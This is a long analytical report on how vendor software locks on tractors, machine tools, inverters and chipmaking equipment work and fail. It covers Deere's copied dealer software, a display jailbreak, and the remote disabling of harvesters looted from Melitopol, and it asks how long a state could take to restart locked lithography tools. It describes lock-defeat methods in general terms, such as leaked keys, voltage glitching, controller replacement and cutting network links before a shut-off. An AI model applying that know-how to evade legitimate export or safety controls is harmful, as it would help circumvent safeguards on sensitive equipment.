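# Bypassing vendor software locks on tractors, machine tools and other industrial equipment

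## What vendor locks are and how they fail

A vendor lock is a control that a manufacturer builds into a machine to stop it, or one of its functions, from working without approval from the manufacturer or its agent. Makers of tractors, trains, machine tools and chipmaking equipment use them. Some want to sell features separately or keep repair work with their own dealers. Others want to make stolen machines useless, or have to satisfy governments that worry about precision machines ending up in weapons plants.

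Owners, repairers, security researchers and governments have all tried to bypass vendor locks, with mixed results. Their attempts offer some evidence of how long a machine stays off when its vendor disables it but a state physically holds it. This matters most for lithography tools, which print chip patterns with light and, according to press reports, have a remote shut-off. A government that broke an agreement limiting its chip production would have the tools in its own buildings but would need to run them against the vendor's will. How long it would take to get them running depends on the kind of lock and on what counts as a tool being "on" again.

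### The parts of a lock

Controllers are small computers that each monitor and control some part of a machine, such as the engine. A large tractor or combine harvester can have 20 or more, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against the tractor maker Deere. Firmware is the software stored in these controllers, and it remains there when the power is off. A device may go its whole life without a firmware update, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) from NIST, the US standards agency. A flaw from the year of manufacture can therefore still be there when someone looks for it. The service tool is the manufacturer's diagnostic software, which a technician connects to the machine to clear faults, pair parts or reprogram controllers.

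Most locks use encryption, digital signatures, or both. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature proves who issued a piece of software and that nobody has changed it since, but does not hide its contents. The manufacturer signs with a private key, a long secret number, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. *RTFM* (2024), a study of platforms for internet-connected devices, states that only the manufacturer can update the firmware as long as the private key stays secure.

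Vehicles usually rely more on the signature than on encryption. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026), an analysis of the security modules inside car controllers, notes that the check at startup typically allows the firmware to remain unencrypted. Someone with the controller on a bench may therefore be able to read the program and find the lock in it, but a changed copy will still fail the signature check.

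But that check is also software, and anyone who can rewrite the software can delete it. The remedy is a hardware root of trust, a key and a check built into a chip, on which all later software checks depend. At power-on, the chip runs a short program that was permanently fixed at the factory. This program verifies the next one before letting it run, and so on up to the software that operates the machine. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains that manufacturers often put roots of trust in hardware so that malicious software cannot tamper with them. If the check uses signatures, the chip needs only a public key rather than a secret one, so an attacker who scans the chip learns nothing useful. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes this point about AI chips. The key must still be protected from replacement.

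### Five kinds of lock

The simplest lock restricts a paid feature. The manufacturer ships the function in every machine and sells a code or licence file that turns it on, which the machine's controller checks. In a well-designed lock, making a valid code requires a private key that never leaves the manufacturer. A lock is poorly designed if the firmware, which the owner already has, contains enough information to work out a valid code.

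Other locks keep a machine stopped or restricted after a fault until a technician connects the service tool. Here too a controller does the checking, but the secret is split between the tool on the technician's laptop and the manufacturer's server. Deere's dealer tool, for example, downloads controller software from a Deere server, according to the FTC.

Parts pairing ties a component to one machine. A 2024 Oregon law on repairing consumer electronics defined it as a manufacturer's practice of using software to identify components through a unique identifier. A controller compares the fitted part's identifier with the one on record, and a physically perfect spare fails the comparison if nobody has registered it. Registration requires the service tool or the vendor's server, so the secret is stored there. For a state that hopes to keep some machines running with parts from others, pairing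 could be a bigger obstacle than the shut-off itself.

A relocation lock detects that someone has moved a machine tool and disables the machine until the maker issues a password. Japan's trade ministry, METI, set terms for these locks in *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), which offers a lighter consent procedure for moves within the destination country. In return, the maker must guarantee that the lock reliably detects any move off the floor where the machine first stood, even to another floor of the same building. The device on the machine runs the check, but the maker holds the password and may release it only once the exporter agrees. Strong vibration can also trigger the lock, according to the warning plate shown in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese machine tool builders' association, JMTBA.

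Remote shut-off comes in two designs, which fail differently. In one, the vendor sends a command over a network, and a controller checks that the command is genuine and carries it out. Only the vendor holds the credential for sending it. If the machine's holder disconnects it from the network in time, the command never arrives. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places, and the same reasoning applies to a machine in a guarded hall.

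Alternatively, a machine can be designed to run only while it has a recent permission, so that withholding renewal stops it. In Petrie's version, the chip generates a single-use random number, the authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, and the chip verifies the licence and tops up an allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance. Saved licences can't be replayed because they don't match the new number. Cutting the network connection would block a stop command, but under this scheme it eventually stops the machine. The stop is delayed because licences need to last for days so that honest customers can keep working through a network failure.

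### Four ways a lock fails

All five kinds of lock run their check inside the machine, where anyone who has the machine can reach it. In a well-designed system, the vendor keeps the secret needed for unlocking. An attacker can obtain that secret, alter the check, replace the controller that runs it, or persuade someone to unlock the machine.

A leaked secret gives whoever receives it the easiest way past a lock. Anyone with the vendor's private key can issue unlimited valid permissions. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a theft but does not rule one out. Service tools are harder to guard than keys because the vendor has to give them to every dealer, and copies of Deere's dealer software have circulated. A copied tool is less useful if it has to fetch files from a server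 the vendor controls.

Altering the check means changing the machine's software, or disturbing the hardware that runs it, so that the machine keeps working even if the check fails. Medam and Bruce list several weaknesses in checks that hardware doesn't enforce: an attacker may replace the startup program, extract keys, or return to an older software version with a valid signature and a known flaw. If hardware enforces the check, the attacker has to find a fault in the chip or in how the rest of the controller relies on it.

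Replacing the controller avoids the cryptography. Any computer that sends the right signals can drive a motor, so an engineering team can replace the locked computer with its own. The team loses everything else the old computer did, including control software that the vendor may have refined for years and the calibration of that particular machine. This loss may be acceptable on a simple machine, but when a machine's accuracy depends on its software, replacing the controller can be close to redesigning a large part of the machine.

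A lock also depends on the people entitled to unlock it. In *Export Control*, the machine tool maker DMG MORI describes a procedure that relies heavily on them. An authorised employee registers the satellite coordinates of the installation site and the name of the colleague who will go there. That colleague takes a second reading on site and confirms that the two match. The procedure makes it difficult to lie about where the machine is, but it does much less to stop a dishonest colleague or a customer who lies about what the machine is for. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) raises a similar problem for AI chip licensing, under which smugglers would have to file false licence applications to keep their chips running.

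A state in open breach of an agreement would find it harder than a smuggler to get the vendor to unlock a machine, because a smuggler can pose as an honest customer, while a vendor that has just shut off a government's machines knows who is asking. The state could still bribe or pressure an individual employee, or steal the key.

### What possession gives the holder

Medam and Bruce assume that nobody can keep attackers away from vehicles, and that some will remove a controller and analyse it "without time pressure". That time gives whoever holds the machine much of their advantage. A team with spare controllers can ruin a few while learning and repeat a measurement thousands of times. The vendor cannot watch the attempts, and cannot send a corrective update to a machine that is off the network.

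A lock need not switch off the whole machine, so the holder may also have a live system to study. *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a request from the Japanese industry bodies JMTBA and CISTEC to the trade ministry, discusses machine tools that can no longer cut because the relocation lock has triggered. It proposes a photograph of the control panel as one way to show the lock's status, so at least part of the electronics is still running.

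Cost also favours the holder. Medam and Bruce argue that defences for mass-produced controllers have to stay affordable, and they accept diminishing returns against highly specialised laboratories, which a well-resourced state has. Bypassing a vehicle lock is therefore weak evidence that a lock designed to resist a state can be bypassed, but better evidence that the ordinary commercial protection on industrial machines can be.

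When a machine has a hardware root of trust, its holder can no longer bypass the lock just by reading and editing the firmware, because the chip will not run the edited version. The holder needs the vendor's key, a flaw in the permanent startup program, or a way to disturb the chip while it performs the check. All of these are attainable. Medam and Bruce mention attacks that briefly upset a chip's voltage or clock signal, using equipment on general sale, and they observe that practical compromises often come from weak boundaries between components rather than from broken cryptography. If the startup program has a flaw, the vendor cannot repair it, because the program cannot be rewritten.

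Petrie proposes locking AI chips with thousands of small checking circuits per chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. He estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a large AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic alongside. The design is only a proposal, and it depends on the lock being on the same chip as the function it protects. Milling machines typically don't meet this condition, because the controller is a separate box in a cabinet that an engineer can unbolt.

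### Three measures of time

Reports that someone "cracked" a lock after some number of weeks can refer to very different achievements. In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes breaking a single lock from breaking every lock that shares a design. Picking a mechanical door lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and pass the method on to people with no skill.

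A first break is the first time someone defeats a lock on one machine. A repeatable break is a method that works on every machine of a model without new research. How much more work a repeatable break takes depends mostly on whether the machines share secrets. If one leaked key opens them all, the first break is already repeatable. Petrie therefore recommends unique secrets wherever a chip has to store any, because opening one machine may then reveal little about the others.

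How well a lock works also depends on how many units an attacker needs to unlock. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A lock that took an attacker a month of laboratory work per unit would serve that purpose well, but would do far less to protect thirty large machines in one factory.

Restored production is the point at which the unlocked machine again makes good parts or wafers at a useful rate. It can come much later than either break, because a vendor usually supplies support as well as permission. Deere's dealers, for example, can look up known fixes and ask Deere's engineers questions, according to the FTC, but defeating the lock alone doesn't give someone access to either.

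Suppose a vendor shuts off forty identical milling machines. In week 3, a team gets one of them to start with a manual fix that works only on that machine's controller. By week 20, the team has a method that works on all forty, but the work has wiped the tables that correct for small errors in each machine's geometry, so the parts come out wrong. The team has to measure every machine and rebuild its tables, and the factory doesn't produce a useful number of good parts until week 60. The "time to crack" could therefore mean 3, 20 or 60 weeks. A newspaper would probably report the first figure, but a government that needs the parts has to plan for 60 weeks, unless it foresaw the shut-off and started work while the machines still ran.

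## John Deere tractors: copied dealer software and a jailbroken display

Deere is the largest maker of agricultural equipment in the United States, and the fight over its software locks is well documented. Farmers have bought copied dealer software, a security researcher has taken control of a tractor's display, and regulators have sued the company. All of them had some success, but the money and effort required varied widely. The locks mostly block repairs, unlike the remote shut-off that reportedly disabled Deere machines stolen in Ukraine in 2022.

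### What farmers could not do without Service ADVISOR

Deere licenses its service tool, Service ADVISOR, to its dealers for a monthly fee per location. The tool connects to a tractor by cable or, in some cases, wirelessly. According to the FTC, technicians use it to clear error codes, reprogram controllers, and run tests and calibrations. Deere supplies the controller software in customised packages called payload files.

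If a controller fails during harvest, the farmer might find a new one and bolt it in the same afternoon, but the tractor stands idle until a dealer's technician comes to install a payload file on the part with Service ADVISOR. Some sensors and valves have the same requirement, which is known as parts pairing. Danny Kluthe, a hog farmer in Nebraska, told his state legislature in 2017 that most new equipment needs a download before anyone can fix it, and that farmers can't wait for the dealer in a busy season, according to Vice's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*.

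Service ADVISOR installs a payload file as Deere supplies it, and the reprogramming function does not let dealers change the file or read its source code. Someone who bribed a dealer would therefore get a repair, or perhaps a copy of the tool, but not the means to write new firmware.

Since 2017 Deere has also offered a reduced version, Customer Service ADVISOR. In early 2025 a one-year subscription cost $3,160 and a renewal $2,560. It gave less diagnostic information than the dealer version and could not reprogram controllers. One Deere employee said the price would be prohibitive for nearly all customers, but that the company could then not "be accused of not making it available". Bosch, Cojali and Texa sell tools that work with Deere machines to varying degrees, but none of these tools can reprogram a Deere controller or clear every error code.

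Deere contested much of this. In *Defendant Deere & Company's Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2025), the company agreed that it had built both tools, that the full version went to dealers, and that some repairs use a service tool. It denied that farmers and independent shops were unable to do essential repairs, and it rejected the description of the customer version as inferior.

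Owners often could not tell in advance whether a fault needed a dealer. The FTC's complaint cites an examination of error codes across 14 families of equipment, which found 2,958 codes that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of these, about 6%, came with a message to contact one. A Deere witness said the company kept no guide to which codes customers could resolve themselves, and that compiling one would take, among other things, 16 hours of specialist engineers' time per model. If no such guide exists, an outsider trying to do without Deere's tool will have to test each fault to find out whether it requires the tool.

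### The trade in copied dealer software

By 2017, some American farmers were using cracked Deere software instead of waiting for dealers. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found that people in Eastern Europe had cracked the software and that members of closed, paid online forums traded it. The reporter paid $25 to join one forum and found dozens of threads from farmers desperate to fix or modify their tractors, according to an extract from the article in Boffo Socko's blog post of the same title, *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*.

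The prices were low for owners of machines worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechPowerUp's *Jailbreaking American Tractors with Ukrainian Firmware* (2017) lists $99 for a program that generated keys for validating parts, $499 for one that encrypted and decrypted payload files, and about $80 for a cable to connect the tractor to a computer. The total, about $678, was roughly a fifth of what Deere charged eight years later for a year of the customer tool.

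A copy of Service ADVISOR could also do more than that tool. Motherboard described it as able to diagnose broken parts, recalibrate tractors and program payload files into controllers. A repaired tractor sits idle until that last step is done, so by Motherboard's account, a farmer with a working copy and the right payload file could finish the repair and go back to the field.

The sale of programs that generate valid keys or decrypt payload files also implies that the secrets behind the locks had leaked or could be worked out from the dealers' software. Someone had to do the difficult work only once. After that, each buyer needed only a laptop, a cable and enough trust in an unknown seller on a forum.

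A price is known, but not how long the original crackers worked or how many people used the copies. Motherboard called the practice increasingly popular, but dozens of forum threads could represent a few hundred farmers or many thousands. In its complaint eight years later, the FTC put the dealers' share of repairs that need the full tool at 100%. That can't be literally true if anyone was still using copies, but it suggests that the trade never grew large enough for the regulator to treat it as competition.

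Copies are cheap, but they don't come with help from Deere's engineers, and a new model needs new payload files, which somebody has to obtain and pass on. Buyers also have no good way to check whether someone has tampered with a download. A copied tool works best on a machine that many other people own and have already repaired.

### Sick Codes and the jailbroken display

Sick Codes is the alias of an Australian security researcher who lives in Asia. In August 2021, he presented flaws affecting Deere and its rival Case IH at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29* (Root, 2021) reports that the flaws were in the companies' web services, not in the tractors or harvesters, but that an attacker could have used them to gain direct control of the machines. In The Record's *Q & A*, a 2022 interview, Sick Codes said that he and a group of other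 hackers had gained access to Deere's customer data and forced the company to adopt a new sign-in system.

The manufacturers began to fix some of the flaws once the research was public. An exploit that relies on a vendor's servers is fragile because the vendor can fix them without touching a tractor. Some right-to-repair supporters were annoyed because they felt that Sick Codes had helped Deere close gaps that owners might have used. He told The Record that their complaints led him to try hardware he owned, which Deere could not quietly fix.

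Sick Codes targeted the display, the touchscreen computer in the cab. Deere uses the same generation of display in many kinds of machine, from combines to sugarcane harvesters, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in all of them. Sick Codes, who said he had never been inside a tractor, bought a unit on eBay for about $7,000. He went through several displays, and iTnews' *Oh Deere* reports that he spent thousands of dollars of his own money on them.

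Wired published a first-hand account of the jailbreak on 13 August 2022, the day of Sick Codes's second DEF CON talk. Precision Farming Dealer's *What Dealers Should Know About the Latest Deere Display Hack* (2022) summarises it for dealers. The jailbreak worked on two display models, the 2630 and the 4240, and took months of trial and error. Sick Codes had to alter the displays' circuit boards to get past the check that distinguishes a dealer from an owner, so the jailbreak could not be done over a network.

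Sick Codes told The Record that, with help from a man in Brazil, he first bypassed the dealer check and restored the system to its factory settings without Deere, using 25 gigabytes of software he had downloaded through the company's own software manager. He then broke the system repeatedly while trying to modify it, and by his count removed the memory chip from the board about fifteen times. iTnews describes one route to dealer-level access as easy, but the lasting change to the hardware was slow and difficult to get right. In the summary of a talk at hardwear.io, a hardware security conference, he wrote that he had persisted for "multiple months". He also claimed to have hacked all four of Deere's telematics gateways, the units that connect machines to the company's network.

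He eventually gained root access and proved it by running a version of the 1990s shooting game Doom set on a farm. More importantly, he told iTnews, he could edit the display's databases, wipe the record of a machine's working hours, and send and receive messages on the network that connects the tractor's controllers. He also accessed more than 1.5 gigabytes of logs that Deere keeps for authorised technicians.

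The first display took Sick Codes months to jailbreak, but he said he could repeat the process in about an hour. Figures comparing a first break with a repeat are rare. His estimate is for someone with his skill working on a display on a workbench. Each unit must also be jailbroken separately, whereas the copied dealer software needed no change to the tractor's hardware.

The method may keep working. The Autopian's *In a Massive Win for Farmers* (2022) reports the researcher's doubt that Deere could fully patch the flaws without encrypting the entire disk, which would require a substantial redesign and would probably never reach displays already in use. Deere had fixed problems on its own servers within a year, but fixing thousands of circuit boards in farmers' sheds would be harder.

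Deere replied that the researcher had relied on invasive and persistent physical access, taken the product apart and reverse engineered its software, and that no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. It also told The Record that any researcher with unrestricted physical access and enough time will eventually manage to interfere with a device, and that no manufacturer is immune. Deere had a motive to make the attack sound exotic, but Medam and Bruce make much the same assumption about vehicles in general.

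### What control of a display does not give

The display is only one of a tractor's many computers. Root access to the display lets someone change what it stores, shows and sends. The engine controller has its own firmware, protected by whatever check that controller performs, so being able to send it messages is not the same as being able to reprogram it.

A jailbroken display also doesn't provide the payload file for a replacement part. The logs could help a good mechanic find a fault, and that may be enough for some repairs. But if the faulty part needs pairing, the farmer still needs the payload file to replace it.

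According to published accounts of the demonstration, Sick Codes showed a game and a command prompt on a display. The accounts don't describe a broken tractor going back to work, although several news outlets ran headlines saying that farmers could now repair their own tractors. In the terms used for the milling machines above, he achieved a first break and probably a repeatable one, but he did not show, or try to show, restored production.

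He did say that someone could use the flaws to build a tool that would make the jailbreak easier. There is little sign that farmers got one. In February 2025, two and a half years after the talk, the FTC still described the dealers' Service ADVISOR in its amended complaint as the only fully functional repair tool in the country. The FTC could have missed a tool that farmers shared quietly, but it would have been unlikely to miss a widely used one.

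The Autopian argues, more hopefully, that many farms have idle weeks in winter, when they could easily spare the display for a few days of work on a bench. Sick Codes told The Record that a lot of farmers had contacted him after the talk, but that someone who wouldn't repair their own phone screen is probably not keen to jailbreak a tractor. He also saw value in the bargaining power owners would gain from being able to tell the manufacturer that there was another way.

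### Repair, safety and the Clean Air Act

The owners' main complaint is delay. Planting and harvesting depend on the weather, and machines break while they are working, so everyone needs the dealer in the same few weeks. KRTV's *FTC Right-to-repair settlement follows years of advocacy in Montana* recalls an interview in which Walter Schweitzer, president of the Montana Farmers Union, made this point. The second complaint is cost. In 2024 dealers generally charged between $130 and $200 an hour, often plus travel, and independent mechanics were almost always substantially cheaper. U.S. PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair rights, estimated in 2023 that farmers could save as much as $1.2 billion a year if manufacturers dropped their restrictions.

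According to The Autopian, Deere told the *Des Moines Register* in March 2022 that it did not support a right to modify embedded software because of safety, emissions and engine performance, and that fewer than 2% of repairs involved such components. The FTC called the safety and environmental concerns unfounded and a pretext. In its complaint, it quotes a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and a Deere employee who named the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, as the company's strategy against such bills. Deere responded in court that the FTC had taken quotations out of context.

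Some of Deere's worry is reasonable. People on the forums wanted to modify tractors as well as fix them, and an owner who could rewrite engine software could switch off pollution controls. But this is an argument against letting owners alter firmware, and Service ADVISOR can't alter it. It installs Deere's files unchanged. Because Deere withheld the tool, some farmers bought a program that could decrypt those files, which is much closer to what Deere said it feared. The 2% figure is also weak evidence, since it counts repairs and not lost days, and a breakdown in harvest week costs a machine's owner far more than one in January.

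Sick Codes argued that opening up repair could hardly make tractors vulnerable, since they already were. His 2021 findings support this argument better than the jailbreak does, because those flaws exposed machines remotely through the manufacturers' own services and had nothing to do with farmers' repair tools. Still, a program that can write to a tractor's controllers is useful to saboteurs as well as mechanics, and distributing it more widely makes it easier for saboteurs to get.

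### What the law opened

Copyright law was the first legal obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including tractor software. In 2015 US copyright authorities exempted land vehicles, explicitly including agricultural ones, and they have renewed the exemption in later rounds. The Security Ledger's *Hobbled by DMCA, Farmers are jail breaking Tractors* (2017) quotes the original wording, which let an owner bypass a lock where necessary for "diagnosis, repair, or lawful modification of a vehicle function". The modified machine still had to meet emission rules.

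The exemption let farmers bypass a lock, but the statute still separately banned trading in tools for that purpose. According to The Security Ledger, it was an open question whether an owner could lawfully download cracked software. A farmer who wrote his own replacement for Service ADVISOR was safe, but presumably very few could do that.

In January 2023 Deere voluntarily agreed, in a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, to give farmers and independent shops access to manuals and diagnostic software. In return, the federation promised to discourage its state organisations from backing repair laws, according to iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair*. The FTC says Deere then maintained that the memorandum required it to provide only the customer version of the diagnostic software.

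John Deere went further on 14 January 2025, the day before the FTC and the first states sued, announcing in *Empowering Farmers Through Innovation* (2025) that owners and independent technicians would be able to reprogram Deere-made controllers. John Deere's *Self-Repair Made Easy* gives 31 July 2025 as the launch date for the new product, Operations Center PRO Service.

Two settlements followed in 2026. In April Deere agreed to pay $99 million to end a class action by farmers. Judge Iain Johnston of the federal court in northern Illinois has preliminarily approved the deal, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026). The money compensates farmers for past repairs but does not unlock the software on their machines.

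Deere's settlement of 8 July 2026 with the FTC and five states (Arizona, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin) requires it to offer farmers and independent shops the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. Plant Services' *FTC and states secure Right to Repair settlement with Deere & Company* lists the locked functions this covers: clearing error codes, reprogramming electronic components, and restarting machines that have shut down over an emissions fault. KRTV also lists connecting replacement parts to a machine's computer, so the settlement covers parts pairing too.

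Future tools fall under the order once more than half of Deere's authorised US dealers have them. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs (CBS News, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Deere must report to the regulators every 60 days while it introduces the tools and then annually (Mondaq, *Right To Repair Alert*, 2026). Deere also pays the states $1 million for their costs and admits no wrongdoing (Stempel, *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions*, 2026). The company welcomed the outcome and said the agreement "formalizes" a commitment it already had (Power Progress, *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute*, 2026).

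The order takes effect only if Johnston approves it. On 6 August, *FTC-Deere Deal Tells Cautionary Tale On Repair Access Limits* (McCulloch, Elmer and Brown, 2026) still described the settlement as proposed.

### Which route opened the most tractors

Although the jailbreak drew the most attention, it probably opened the fewest machines, perhaps none outside Sick Codes' own collection of displays. The copied software put tractors back to work for a few hundred dollars each, but nobody has counted how many. The July settlement will cover far more machines than either method if the court approves it, because any owner who needs the tool will be able to ask for it. The United States had at least 1.8 million pieces of Deere agricultural equipment in 2023, although many of them are too old or too simple to need the tool.

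But the law unlocks a tractor by requiring Deere to cooperate. The payload files still come from Deere, and an owner who gets the dealer's tool gets only the dealer's permissions. A government that a vendor has cut off for breaking an agreement can't expect a court to order the vendor to help. The leaked software is the better precedent for such a government because it needed no cooperation from Deere and worked on many machines.

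That leak also depended on Deere's large dealer network. Its dealers had 1,557 locations in the United States and Canada in 2023, and a copy could have leaked from any location that used the full tool. A manufacturer that services a few hundred machines with its own engineers has far fewer copies that could leak.

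## Remote shut-off in use: tractors stolen from Melitopol

In spring 2022, a remote lock disabled Deere machines that Russian soldiers had looted from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Deere's repair locks, by contrast, hinder the machines' owners, who can still call a dealer. Fylyppov and Lister reported the case for CNN on 1 May 2022 in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, and most later accounts repeat their report.

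### Twenty-seven machines

Russian forces had occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, since early March. According to a contact there, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons, troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from the dealer, Agrotek. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 pieces of machinery worth nearly $5 million in total. The combines were worth $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers came in the mornings and the evenings. At least one of the trucks they used appeared to be military.

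It is less certain how many of the machines reached Chechnya. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) reports that all 27 did, and CNN's opening lines suggest the same. But further down, CNN reports that some went only to a nearby village. So although 27 were stolen, fewer may have been locked.

The machines had GPS, which let the Ukrainian side follow them for more than 700 miles to the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. There, the contact said, the thieves found that they "could not even turn them on". When CNN published its report, the equipment was apparently at a farm near Grozny, and the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection.

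All this comes from one person, who presumably wanted the theft to fail. It has some support from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen. After Agrotek posted about the thefts on Facebook, Väderstad commented that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working, according to the German broadcaster DW. Väderstad may have known this first-hand or heard it from the dealer.

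### Who sent the command

Fylyppov and Lister do not say who locked the machines, and other outlets disagreed. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited Agrotek. Trekkerweb's headline, *John Deere vergrendelt door Russen gestolen landbouwmachines*, credited Deere itself. Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credited "the owners", which could mean the dealership or customers. All three were retelling the CNN story, so their answers look more like guesses than separate findings.

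It matters who sent the command because whoever can lock a machine can usually unlock it too. The soldiers controlled the dealer's premises in Melitopol, so if the dealer's account was enough, they could have tried to steal a password or threaten an employee. But Agrotek had eight stores, so staff in another town could have sent the command and then shut their Melitopol colleagues out of the system. If only Deere could send it, pressure on local staff would have achieved nothing. A vendor that wants to cut off a country where it has service engineers would have to plan for the same problem.

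### How a shut-off reaches a machine

A farm machine's telematics gateway usually connects to the manufacturer's servers over the mobile phone network. A John Deere subscription agreement that covers Ukraine and Russia describes the company's telematics systems as a combination of hardware, software and services sold through dealers (John Deere, 2018).

In a typical design, someone with an authorised account tells the server to stop a particular machine. The server sends the command over the mobile network, and the gateway passes it to a controller. The controller stores the locked status in memory that keeps its contents without power, and from then on prevents the engine from starting. Cutting the connection then no longer helps the thief, because the machine stays locked until it receives a valid release or someone alters the stored status or replaces the controller. The press accounts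 don't show how closely the Melitopol lock followed this pattern.

If the machine is offline when the vendor sends the command, the server can keep the command and deliver it when the gateway next connects, perhaps months later when somebody wants a software update. A machine that never reconnects keeps running unless it needs regular permission or can lock itself. A geofence, a virtual boundary that the machine compares with its GPS position, could trigger such a lock without a network. DW reports that the stolen machines had geofencing, but only as part of how their owners tracked them.

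The thieves evidently left the gateways connected on at least some machines, because these were still sending their positions from Chechnya. It is unclear when the lock took effect. The soldiers may have driven the harvesters onto the trucks, in which case the command arrived later, or winched them aboard already locked. If the machines were still unlocked when they left Melitopol, disconnecting the gateways first might have prevented the shut-off. Looters in a hurry could easily miss this step, but a government that had planned to break an agreement would probably think of it.

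### The Deye inverters

A civilian shut-off two years later gives more detail about offline machines. In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and showed an error message. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shut-off to 15 November.

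The cause seems to have been a dispute over sales territory. Deye builds inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which had reportedly held exclusive US rights since 2018. Tom Brennan, Sol-Ark's chief technology officer, wrote on a solar forum that its engineers had designed the hybrid inverters and that Deye manufactured them. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a thread on an electricians' forum, the user solarken wrote that other sellers were importing inverters under Deye's own brand and that some buyers did not know theirs were unauthorised.

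Deye cited safety, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the United States without certification under UL, the American safety standard. But the messages on the dead inverters mentioned exclusivity agreements, though there would be no need to mention those in a safety check. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, pointed out this wording in a statement on 19 November.

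Nobody seems to have counted the affected inverters independently. Deye said that "a few" had shown the message, all in the United States. That location claim is doubtful, because BornCity also collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica, and the message itself gave contacts for owners in Pakistan and Britain. Deye also had an interest in reporting a low number.

Deye also denied controlling the devices remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the warning if the check fails. Utility Dive reports that unnamed sources told Reuters inverters in the United States and elsewhere "were disabled from China" that November, but its summary does not name the manufacturer. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Deye*, a page on a consumer-advocacy wiki, likewise describes a deliberate shut-off of internet-connected inverters.

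These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If an inverter needs a server's approval to run, no employee has to shut it down manually, but someone at the company still decides which serial numbers the server approves. BornCity concluded from a statement by Sol-Ark that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If this is right, inverters stopped when the server denied approval but kept running when they received no response. Petrie's expiring licences would eventually have stopped the offline inverters too.

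Keeping a device offline can also be harder than owners expect. Deye had sold small inverters in Germany without a required safety relay, and later offered owners a free relay box. Some owners didn't install it and instead used their routers to block the addresses of Deye's update servers, which left the inverters connected to the internet. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, updates then apparently arrived from other addresses, and inverters without the relay stopped feeding power into the grid.

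Unplugging the cable may not be enough either. In May 2025 TechCentral carried a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that US experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. The two would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. If the claim is true, a utility's firewall would not stop a command sent through a hidden radio. A state with a few valuable machines could search them for radios or put them in a shielded building, but homeowners can't realistically do that.

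The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added new foreign-made inverters of this kind to its list of restricted equipment on 28 July 2026, after security agencies cited cybersecurity and supply chain risks, according to Miller's *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots* (2026). In August it narrowed the rule to inverters that work alongside the public grid. For those, it also covered any model designed to accept a communication part, according to Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*. Manufacturers may therefore be unable to avoid the rule by shipping the radio separately.

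Deye advised owners whose inverters had stopped to contact their seller or Deye itself for approval. Sol-Ark offered them equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of December. A BornCity reader with a house in Costa Rica commented that Deye took 16 days to supply an unlocking code, during which the house had no power or water. The inverter then had different firmware, and the owner needed Deye's help again to install the newest version. The comment is unverified, but it gives a rough idea of how long a cooperative customer might wait.

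### What became of the harvesters

There appears to be no later public report of the Melitopol machines working or being stripped for parts. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* described some of them as "abandoned" at a farm near Grozny, but this is probably a rewording of CNN's remark that the equipment was "languishing" there, rather than a new sighting.

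The lack of news does not show that the lock held. The Ukrainian side had good reason to publicise a failed theft, and it could see where the machines were. A thief who got a harvester running would have had every reason to keep quiet, and a working combine in a Chechen field would not have looked unusual. The consultants could also have given up without anyone reporting it. The lack of news is slight evidence that they did not offer their work as a service to other owners of locked machines, because they would have had to advertise it. But they could have advertised in closed forums, as the sellers of copied dealer software did.

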